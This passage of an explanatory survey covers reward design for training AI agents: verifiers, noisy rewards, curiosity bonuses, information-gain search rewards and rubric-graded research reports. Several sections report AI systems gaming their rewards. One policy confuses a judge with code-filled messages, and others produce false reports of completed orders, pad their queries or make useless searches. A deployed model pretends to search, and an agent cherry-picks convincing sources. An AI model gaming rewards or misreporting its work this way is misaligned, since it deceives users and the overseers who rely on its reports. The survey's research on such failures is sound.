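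People also disagree about what counts as success, for example when a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier's kappa with human labels was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. Agreement can be much higher on tasks with explicit criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, reports 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 on 100 attempts.

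### When do wrong rewards only slow learning?

A judge with a precision of only 14% can still improve a policy. If 10% of the policy's attempts succeed and it learns to imitate the accepted attempts perfectly, its success rate rises to 14%. By the formula above, precision is higher than the original success rate whenever the judge accepts a larger share of successes than of failures.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same condition for GRPO. A successful attempt earns an average reward of t and a failed one an average of f. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected difference in advantage is

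$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{success}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{failure}]=\frac{t-f}{\sigma}$$

If t is greater than f, failures become rarer with every update, and in this idealised model they eventually disappear. Noise affects only how long that takes. If f is greater, training makes the policy steadily worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this switch from improvement to decline by training a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

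Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise such training can tolerate. They trained language models to write Python code and reversed every test result in some groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, one model's final score stayed within a percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with correct rewards, although the true loss could be almost three points. Above 30%, its score fell substantially. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but at 20% there are four correct groups for every reversed one.

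Errors on individual answers lowered the score more. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of answers, chosen separately, the best score was 0.864 instead of 0.900. These errors are more like those of a web judge, which gets some attempts in a group right and others wrong. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a larger model as the judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, both well above the policy's 0.487 before training.

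In the experiments with artificial noise, the errors were random and changed each time the same problem came up, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. But a judge that accepts false reports of an order makes the same mistake every time, so a policy could learn to produce such reports.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts really order the hose, and the judge accepts 88% of them. Another 50 attempts only report an order, and the judge accepts 95% of those, perhaps because their closing messages are more confident. It rejects the other 850. Its overall false-positive rate is about 5%, which looks excellent. If the policy imitates the accepted attempts perfectly, its success rate rises from 10% to 65% in the first round. But all the remaining failures are now false reports, which the judge accepts more often than real orders. False reports therefore make up a larger share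 of attempts after each later round, and after the tenth they outnumber real orders, even though the judge's acceptance rate rises throughout.

The same mechanism made wrong-drawer failures more common in the robot experiment, but here the false reports also replace real successes.

### An answer that confused the judge

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that found such a weakness during training. The benchmark simulates a phone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of the actions the task requires. Exact rules check details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text.

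This combination agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts and had a precision of 99%. When the same language model judged whole attempts without the rules, agreement was 72% and precision was 53%.

But when Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action these tasks require is sending a message with the answer, so the reward depended mostly on how a language model judged that text. The policy began to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which gave no useful answer but confused the judge into accepting them.

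Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task, and the exploit did not return in later training runs. The check addresses an exploit that someone had already noticed. A test on ordinary attempts would probably not have revealed the problem, because an agent has little reason to write such messages until training rewards them.

### What a completed order leaves out

A verifier may judge the order correctly and still miss things that matter to the user. Before checkout, the agent might add a warranty, subscribe the user to a newsletter or type their phone number into a pop-up that offers a discount. If the verifier checks only for the hose, the agent still earns the full reward. A step limit or a discount factor can favour these actions if accepting an offer takes fewer clicks than finding the link to decline it. The agent then has the same incentive as a cleaning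 robot that knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster.

The *GAIA2* verifier catches extra purchases because the agent's state-changing actions must match the required ones in both number and kind. It also fails an agent that adds a calendar entry in the wrong place and then corrects it, though a check of the final state would pass that agent. But someone has to list every required action in advance, and the verifier rejects reasonable alternatives, such as sending a message through a different app.

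Another option is to ask a judge to look for side effects. Lù and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, and one version of the judge found 71% of the attempts that experts had flagged. But only 7% of its warnings were correct, so a training penalty based on them would mostly punish harmless behaviour.

After scoring the task's criteria, Rosset and colleagues search separately for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. If the agent adds an unrequested item to the basket, an otherwise successful attempt can be marked as a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) also reviews attempts step by step, but its judge scores progress towards subgoals, so a harmful action may count only as a lack of progress.

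### Pages designed to mislead

Some websites are designed to cause side effects. They tick a subscription box in advance, disguise an advertisement as a download button, or make an offer large and colourful and the option to decline it small and grey. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such designs misled agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time.

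They propose a second model, called the evaluator, that checks each click before the agent makes it. The evaluator sees the screenshot, the task and the position of the click. It labels the click as useful, useless or deceptive and states its confidence, γ, between 0 and 1. Its training reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if the label is right}\\ -\alpha\,\omega\,\gamma & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

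The weight ω is 1 if the evaluator rejects a useful click and 10 if it approves a deceptive one. The factor α adjusts the penalty according to how ambiguous the click's position is. The penalty is therefore largest when the evaluator confidently approves a deceptive click.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,407 screenshots, 497 of which contain a deceptive element. Of these, 200 came from real websites, and the researchers generated the rest. They trained an evaluator with GRPO, then had another model turn its remaining mistakes into written advice, which they added to the evaluator's instructions. The agent carries out a click only if the evaluator rates it as useful. Otherwise, the agent has to try again.

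They tested three agents on 200 tasks. The table shows the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent that fell for the most traps.

| Set-up | Clicked something deceptive | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| With a small evaluator | 0% | 35.5% |
| With a larger evaluator | 1.5% | 58.0% |

The small evaluator made the agent safe but less useful, while the larger one improved both safety and usefulness. Task success rose partly because the evaluator also rejects clicks that would do nothing, which gives the agent another chance to find the right button.

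The other two agents clicked on deceptive elements in only 2% and 4% of tasks to begin with, but this doesn't mean they recognised the traps. They completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, and one of them mostly clicked on parts of the page that did nothing. An agent that seldom manages to click a button will avoid most deceptive ones by accident, so a low rate of deceptive clicks is reassuring only if the agent also completes its tasks.

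When Zhang and colleagues removed the severity weight, which made the penalties unequal, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%, while its overall pass rate fell only from 55.9% to 51.4%. Giving the written advice to a proprietary model without training the evaluator had a much smaller effect, reducing deceptive clicks only from 25% to 19%.

All these tests used still screenshots, so they don't show how the system handles pop-ups that appear later or pages that change after a click. The evaluator also blocks bad clicks without changing the agent's training. If the agent's reward still checks only for the hose, training may keep teaching it to accept the warranty, and the evaluator will have to block that click every time.

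## How can finding things out be turned into a reward?

When an agent orders a drain hose, the shop's database records the order, and a verifier can check it. If the user only wants to know which hose fits, success means that the user has learned something, which no database or sensor records. Training therefore needs a measurable substitute. Researchers have tried rewarding the agent for seeing things it failed to predict, for giving an answer that matches a stored one, and for each search that makes the stored answer more probable.

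### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards are the oldest of these. A second network predicts what the agent will see next, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, which encourages the agent to move on.

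Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pointed out that the error shouldn't be measured pixel by pixel. Leaves in a breeze move unpredictably, so the agent might watch them for ever. Their system compares *features* instead, short lists of numbers that describe an image. A network learns the features by working out, from two consecutive images, which action the agent took between them. The leaves are no help with that, so the features have no reason to include them. The reward at step t is

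$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where φ(s_{t+1}) stands for the features of the next image, φ̂(s_{t+1}) for the prediction and η for a scaling factor. With this reward alone, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested such rewards in 54 environments without telling the agent its score. In about three-quarters of the 48 Atari games, the curious agent collected more points than one that acted at random. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers tend to put new sights where they want players to go. In Pong, however, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

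In one experiment, an agent started in a nine-room maze, as far as possible from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With that reward alone, it never got there. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to get there every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough, unlike the agent in the thought experiment, which never leaves the screen. Features based on the agent's own actions don't solve the television problem, because the agent's action changes the picture.

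The trap follows from the reward. Burda and colleagues define surprise as −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the television picks one of eight pictures at random, even a perfect predictor gives each a probability of 1/8, so every switch earns ln 8, or about 2.1. With invented figures for a new corridor, four visits to each might go like this:

| | Surprise on visits 1 to 4 | Total surprise | Total reduction in surprise |
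| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Television | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 8.4 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent when errors shrink over time, as in the last column. The agent then gets a reward for exploring the corridor until it knows it, and gets none for watching the television once the network has learned that the pictures are random.

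The reduction in prediction error is much harder to compute than the error itself. The software would have to compare the network's predictions for the same kind of situation before and after the network learned from it. An agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, and every update changes the network's predictions for all situations. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

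Later projects have used approximations. *How to Stay Curious* estimates how much of the error is unavoidable noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains its features to be similar for neighbouring frames, so the random pictures get almost the same features and become easy to predict.

Even a perfect measure of how much an agent learns would not show whether anyone wants to know what it learned. A browser agent rewarded on this measure could score well by reading about any unfamiliar subject, regardless of what the user asked.

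### Questions with known answers

Most search agents therefore train on questions whose short answers are already known. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" An agent must first find that the psychologist was Wilhelm Wundt, then that his father was Maximilian Wundt.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, set out a simple version of this training, which others have widely copied. It works as follows:

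1. The policy, a language model, receives the question and an instruction to reason first, then either search or answer.
2. If it writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses it and sends the query to a search engine.
3. The software adds the three best-matching passages, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, to the policy's input. The policy then carries on writing.
4. This repeats until the policy gives an answer or runs out of turns. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a sentence telling it to rethink.
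5. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. PPO or GRPO then updates the policy.

Jin and colleagues gave no reward for searching, but their agent searched more often as training went on. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven question sets. A system that searched once and then answered got 30.4%, and a model trained by reward without a search engine got 27.6%.

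#### Why the update skips the retrieved text

The record of an attempt contains both the words the policy wrote and the passages the search engine returned. An ordinary update would change the probability of all of them, so after a correct answer the policy would become more likely to produce the Wikipedia passages, which it only had to read. If the policy wrote 100 tokens and the search engine returned 1,500, about 94% of the tokens in the update would come from the search engine.

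Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved tokens from the update, a technique called *loss masking*. The policy still reads the passages, and the update changes how it reasons about them and what it searches for next. Without the mask, the average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. Newer work, such as *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026), also uses loss masking.

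#### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match is strict about wording, as with the verifier that rejected a full sentence about Acadia National Park. Many projects use word overlap instead, known as the *F1 score*:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer}+\text{words in the stored answer}}$$

For the Wundt question, "His father was Maximilian Wundt" has five words, two of which match the reference answer, so its word-overlap score is 4/7, or 0.57. "Wilhelm Wundt" is the wrong man but shares the surname, so it scores 2/4, or 0.50. Exact match gives both answers 0. Word overlap gives the correct answer some credit, but only slightly more than the wrong one.

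#### Making the questions harder

The questions can also be too easy to teach an agent to carry out long searches. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared four training methods under the same conditions and found that eight searches were almost always enough for the questions in the usual collections. Raising the limit from 4 searches to 32 in both training and testing lowered scores by four to six percentage points for three of the four methods.

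Developers make harder questions by joining easier ones, as in the Wundt example. Newer pipelines start from a fact, follow links from page to page to collect related facts, and then ask for one of them. They may also make the clues vaguer. In 2025, for instance, Alibaba's WebSailor project replaced exact dates and names with less specific descriptions. The agent then can't find the answer just by typing a clue into a search engine, but the reward still takes little computation because the pipeline started with the answer. Vaguer clues also raise the risk that a second answer fits them but earns nothing.

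### Right answers after bad searches

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent found it by searching. Suppose an agent attempts the question "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" twice, and the stored answer is "1889". In the first attempt, it searches for "famous towers", learns nothing useful and answers "1889" from memory. In the second, it searches for the tower's completion date, reads the right article and answers "31 March 1889". Exact match gives the first attempt 1 and the second 0. If these two attempts make up a whole GRPO group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the useless query more likely and the good one less likely.

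Zhao and colleagues found signs of many such lucky guesses. They trained on 9,000 questions from collections that list the documents supporting each answer. For 3,321 of the questions, some of those documents were missing from the copy of Wikipedia the agent searched. The agent trained on exact match still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once.

In 831 of these cases every attempt in the group was right, so the policy didn't change. The other 866 groups, almost 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong answers, and the update favoured whatever the agent had done before answering correctly. Some of the right answers may have come from other articles that contained the fact. But adding the missing documents before training improved final scores by two to six points, more than the choice of training method usually did. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the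 affected questions from training, results with the two versions of Wikipedia were within about a point of each other.

They also checked whether training had improved the queries themselves. At each step of the trained agent's searches, they gave the same history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. Rewarding correct answers had taught the agent to avoid documents it had already seen, but its queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's.

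### Paying for each gain in information

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (not the Wang behind the milestones for web agents), score each search separately. After every search, their software puts the stored answer where the agent's own answer would go and reads off the probability that the model gives it. The reward for turn t is the rise in the logarithm of that probability:

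$$r_t=\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t})-\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t-1})$$

Here q is the question, a is the stored answer, and o_{≤t} is everything the agent has written and read up to turn t. If the answer has several tokens, the logarithm is averaged over them.

The following probabilities for the Wundt question are invented and assume the answer is a single token. Before any search, the model assigns "Maximilian Wundt" a probability of 2%.

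| Search | Probability afterwards | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "father of experimental psychology" | 10% | ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.61 |
| "Wundt laboratory in Leipzig" | 8% | ln(0.08/0.10) = −0.22 |
| "Wilhelm Wundt parents" | 80% | ln(0.80/0.08) = +2.30 |

The rewards add up to 3.69, which is ln(0.80/0.02). As with potential-based bonuses, the intermediate values cancel, so the agent can't gain by losing information and finding it again. The searches also earn different rewards even if the agent's final answer is wrong, so the agent can still learn from a group of failed attempts.

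Wang and colleagues adjust each reward by subtracting the group's average gain and dividing by the standard deviation. A search that changes nothing gets a negative reward if searches in that group help on average, and a positive one if they hurt. They then credit each turn with its own adjusted reward plus all later ones, which blurs the differences between searches. With the unadjusted figures above, the detour to Leipzig would get −0.22 + 2.30 = 2.08, almost as much as the search that found the father.

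The final answer earns a separate reward for word overlap. The table shows average word-overlap scores across seven collections of questions, multiplied by 100.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained more, probably because more of its groups failed completely and taught it nothing under the ordinary reward.

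The middle row shows that optimising the reward didn't ruin the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that it shows their reward is safe from reward hacking, which is a stronger claim. They also removed the final answers from correct attempts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out each answer from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded for 92.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts, compared with 89.0% after ordinary GRPO. But reasoning that states a lucky guess would also pass this test.

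#### Does it hold up in other hands?

Zhao and colleagues trained with information gain in five combinations of model and search-command format. It never had the best average, while the plain exact-match reward did in three of the five. With Qwen3-8B and its usual format, exact match scored 49.5% and information gain 49.1%, but with an older base model the scores were 45.5% and 29.7%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the weaker model's probabilities were too unreliable to serve as a reward. They used a fixed copy of Wikipedia and at most four searches, whereas Wang and colleagues used Google and up to ten turns, so the two papers don't test quite the same thing.

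The reward also changed how the agents searched. The comparison below uses 2,000 questions the agents had not trained on. GiGPO compares searches that different attempts made from similar situations, and Tree-GRPO splits attempts partway through and compares the branches.

| Method | Searches per question | Supporting documents found | Overlap with earlier results | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
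| Exact match only | 2.0 | 37.2% | 4.2% | 64.0% |
| Information gain | 3.0 | 43.1% | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 1.7 | 49.6% | 10.5% | 63.5% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.1 | 39.8% | 26.5% | 59.5% |

Zhao and colleagues call the agent trained on information gain an over-searcher. When its final answer is wrong, the rewards for single searches dominate the update, which they think pushes it to keep searching. But this agent also got the most answers right in this comparison. Much of the overlap in its queries comes from searching for longer, and the untrained model's next query would have had an overlap of 36.0% given the same history.

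#### When the gain misleads

Because the reward measures how much closer the agent gets to one stored answer, it penalises the agent for finding another valid one. Wang and colleagues give the example of the training question "Who is the author of Childhood?", which fits several books. When the agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, it received −0.81 because the stored answer was a different author. An exact-match reward would also have marked Sarraute wrong, but this reward penalises the search as well.

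The gain can also be misleading when the model can already answer without searching. Liang and colleagues measure the gain differently, by comparing the documents that a search returned with random documents from other questions. In their Eiffel Tower example, the model could already answer "1889", but it assigned that answer an average log-probability of −0.42 with the real article and −0.18 with the random documents, so a sensible search scored −0.24. The article also mentions 1887, which slightly lowered the probability of "1889".

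They ignore gains between −0.5 and +0.5 for this reason. Two further corrections answer tricks that appeared in training:

- When negative gains counted in full, the agent learned to avoid searching. Multiplying them by 0.1 fixed this.
- When every word of a query earned the bonus, the agent padded its queries. Dividing the bonus by the query's length removed the incentive.

With all the corrections, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% exact match, compared with 39.1% with full penalties, 40.8% without the length correction and 40.3% with no reward for information gain. The model with all the corrections also didn't over-search. It averaged 1.3 searches on simple questions, compared with 2.0 for a similar agent without the reward, and 2.4 on questions that needed several facts.

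Other successors change what the gain is measured against or what it is used for. *CIGPO* (2026) takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, so the reward doesn't drift as the policy learns. *A²TGPO* (2026) compares each search only with others at the same stage. That seems sensible because Liang and colleagues found that, even before training, first searches produce larger gains than later ones. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to choose which unfinished attempts to extend.

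### Paying for the search itself

Rewarding an agent for every search can encourage it to make useless ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each search earns 0.2, and the agent can search up to four times. It answers 60% of questions correctly from memory and 90% after one good search. That search adds 0.3 to the expected return by improving the answer, while three more searches for anything at all add 0.6. The best policy is therefore to make one good search and then use up the remaining three, much like the arm that kept grasping and releasing the cup.

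*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) gave such a bonus to an agent that searched only once before answering, so it couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly. The agent could earn up to 0.2 for running the search tool, even with an irrelevant query, and up to 0.5 if the stored answer appeared in the results. Crediting these rewards to the search turn, instead of merging them into one score for the attempt, raised exact match from 33.5% to 50.1%.

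Rewarding the agent only when the answer appears in the search results is safer, but the agent could put its guess in the query. A search for "Eiffel Tower 1889" will return pages that contain 1889 whether or not the agent needed them. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards overlap between the retrieved passages and the stored answer, so the same trick might work there.

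Wang and colleagues' reward is harder to earn with useless searches because an irrelevant page usually doesn't change the probability. But they measure the whole turn, including the agent's reasoning, so a correct guess could raise the probability even if the search was useless. Liang and colleagues remove most of this problem by comparing documents while keeping the query the same.

Rewarding each search teaches an agent to search just to collect the reward, and at least one deployed model has pretended to search. Penalizing searches risks teaching the agent to search too little, as Liang and colleagues' full penalties showed. Jin and colleagues' agent came to search more without any reward for searching, so a separate bonus may be unnecessary when searching improves the answers.

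### Was the question worth asking, and did the agent read enough?

None of these rewards depends on whether the question was good. A curious agent chooses what to look at, but its reward comes from its own prediction errors. A search agent gets its questions from a file. If a user asks for the cheapest drain hose for a dishwasher, but the problem is a broken pump, an agent trained on stored answers gets no reward for pointing that out.

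*InfoPO* trains agents to clear up vague requests by rewarding turns whose feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. But a misleading reply can also change the agent's plans, so the method still depends on the result of the final task to separate useful changes from harmful ones.

The rewards are no better at measuring whether the agent has read enough. Exact match gives the same reward for an answer from one unreliable page as for one that three independent sources confirm. Information gain adds little reward for checking, because once the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, a second source can add at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Liang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would normally reduce that to zero, and they describe a second search on a simple question as "usually an unnecessary verification". That is often true in training, where the file already contains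 the right answer, but a user who doesn't have the answer may need the second source to find out that the first was wrong.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited in open-ended settings because it needs known answers. If a user wants a long report on whether to repair or replace a dishwasher, there is no stored answer whose probability a search could raise.

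## How can research be rewarded when no single answer is right?

Two good reports on whether to repair or replace a dishwasher might have almost no sentences in common. Researchers have therefore trained agents on people's preferences between answers and, more recently, on scores from a judge that grades each report against a list of criteria.

### Asking people which answer is better

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The model then wrote a paragraph-length answer from these passages. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

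The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, nearly all of them from the Reddit questions. The full procedure for a comparison had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and the passages it cites.
3. Rate how trustworthy those sources are.
4. Mark how well the sources support each claim and whether the claim is relevant.
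5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

For most of the project, labellers had to complete only the last step in nine out of ten comparisons. A comparison still took about 10 minutes on average, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours. Two labellers agreed 73% of the time. Training used only the final verdict, which a reward model learned to predict by the same rule that Christiano and colleagues had used for backflips.

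The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward model helped less. People preferred its answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64.

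The labellers judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, because finding out whether it was true would have been difficult and subjective. The reward therefore depended on sources that the model had selected. Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to cherry-pick sources that labellers will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. For example, a source could support every claim in an answer that cites two pages recommending replacing a dishwasher and leaves out five that recommend repairing it.

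They saw early signs of this, because the model usually accepted a question's assumptions. In a small test, they wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though there were too few questions to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the false belief. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, in which models learn to find evidence for and against a claim.

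### From a verdict to a list of criteria

A comparison shows which answer a person preferred, but not what was wrong with the other. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train a *deep research agent*, a language model that searches, reads and writes a cited report. The judge gives each criterion k a score s_k of 0, 0.5 or 1. If w_k is the criterion's weight, the report's score is

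$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A negative weight marks a fault, so a score of 1 on that criterion means that the report has the fault. Here is an invented rubric for the dishwasher question:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the cost of the repair with the price of a new machine | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimates how long the repaired machine will last | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
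| Copies long passages from its sources | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 3 and the positive weights to 5, so the score is 0.6. Without the copying, it would be 0.8. The denominator leaves out negative weights, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores exactly 1. A report that copies and meets no positive criterion would score −0.2.

Shao and colleagues argue that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases than a single question about overall quality. But a strength that the criteria don't cover earns no reward, so the result depends heavily on how the criteria are written.

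### Criteria that change during training

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated about 16,000 searches and answers, most of them by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. It worked as follows:

1. Before training, software searches the web or a collection of scientific papers for each question. A language model reads the results and writes the initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. About 4,000 of the questions came with criteria from an existing dataset, which the researchers kept.
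2. In each training step, the agent writes eight reports on the same question, searching as it goes.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight attempts and the current criteria, then proposes new ones. Positive criteria describe strengths or useful facts that only some of the reports contain. Negative criteria describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion, and GRPO updates the agent.
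5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same score. Of the rest, it keeps at most five per question, choosing those whose scores vary most.

Deleting a criterion that gives every report the same score loses little at that moment, since GRPO subtracts the group's average. But the rule deletes criteria that no report meets as well as those that all of them meet. If none of the eight reports checks whether the dishwasher is under a safety recall, the rule would delete a new criterion about recalls, however important it is.

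The search results made the criteria more specific. A specific criterion names the benchmarks a report should discuss, whereas a passing mention of benchmarks can satisfy a vague one. Of the criteria that a language model wrote without searching, 22% required specific facts, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training.

A small experiment shows why new criteria can help. Shao and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on a single request to write a survey of a field of AI research. Some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code, which nobody had anticipated when writing the initial rubric. After GPT-4.1 added criteria penalizing the code, such answers became less common. In the main experiments, adding new criteria raised average benchmark scores by up to two points over the initial search-based criteria alone.

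### Rewarding citations, searches and format

The agent also earned rewards that didn't depend on the rubric. The format reward checked for a marked final answer, at least one citation and at least one search. The search reward was the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1, so any three searches earned the full amount.

The citation reward required more work. A language model splits the report into claims and gives each a *recall* score of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages support it fully, partly or not at all. *Precision* is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 0 if it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't. The two scores combine into

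$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}}$$

which counts as 0 if both are 0. The final citation reward is

$$r_{\text{cite}}=0.6\,\overline{F_1}+0.4\,V$$

where the first term uses the average over all claims, and V is the share of citations that point to a passage the agent really retrieved.

Suppose a report makes three claims. The first cites a source that fully supports it, the second cites one that only partly supports it, and the third needs a citation but has none. The F₁ scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.56. If both citations point to real passages, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or about 0.73. A report that attached a real but irrelevant passage to every claim would still earn 0.4.

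This reward can detect an invented citation or one that doesn't support its claim. But it checks only the passages the report cites, so the agent can still leave out contrary evidence without penalty, which is the cherry-picking that worried Nakano and colleagues.

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and the checks slowed training. In a side experiment from step 650 to step 1,300, the agent did about as well either way, averaging 61.2 on the benchmarks without the reward and 60.6 with it. But citations got worse later in the main run, and the researchers switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The side experiment may have been too short to show this decline.

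#### Half the reward without the rubric

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, used a similar mixture of rewards:

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.2\,R_{\text{cite}}+0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

Half of the maximum reward is therefore available without meeting a single criterion in the rubric. The mixture also lets good citations make up for missing content. Suppose two reports both earn the full format and search rewards:

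| Report | Rubric | Citations | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better content | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Better citations | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.755 |

The report with better citations wins, although it meets much less of the rubric. This may be what a designer wants, because readers can check a well-cited report more easily. But the weights determine how much content an agent can give up for better citations, and *DEEPRUBRIC*'s main comparisons don't test whether readers would accept that trade.

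The half of the reward that attempts earn in full rarely matters for long, because a reward that every attempt in a group earns doesn't affect GRPO's comparison between them. Shao and colleagues found that their format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that. Citations continue to affect the comparison as long as the attempts in a group differ in how well they cite.

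### How good were the resulting reports?

Shao and colleagues tested their agent on four benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 covers scientific literature and also scores citations, HealthBench covers medical questions, ResearchQA scholarly questions, and DeepResearchBench general research.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
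| ASearcher, 7 billion parameters | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, before training | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

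(The paper gives an average of 53.9 after imitation, although the four scores in that row average 54.5.)

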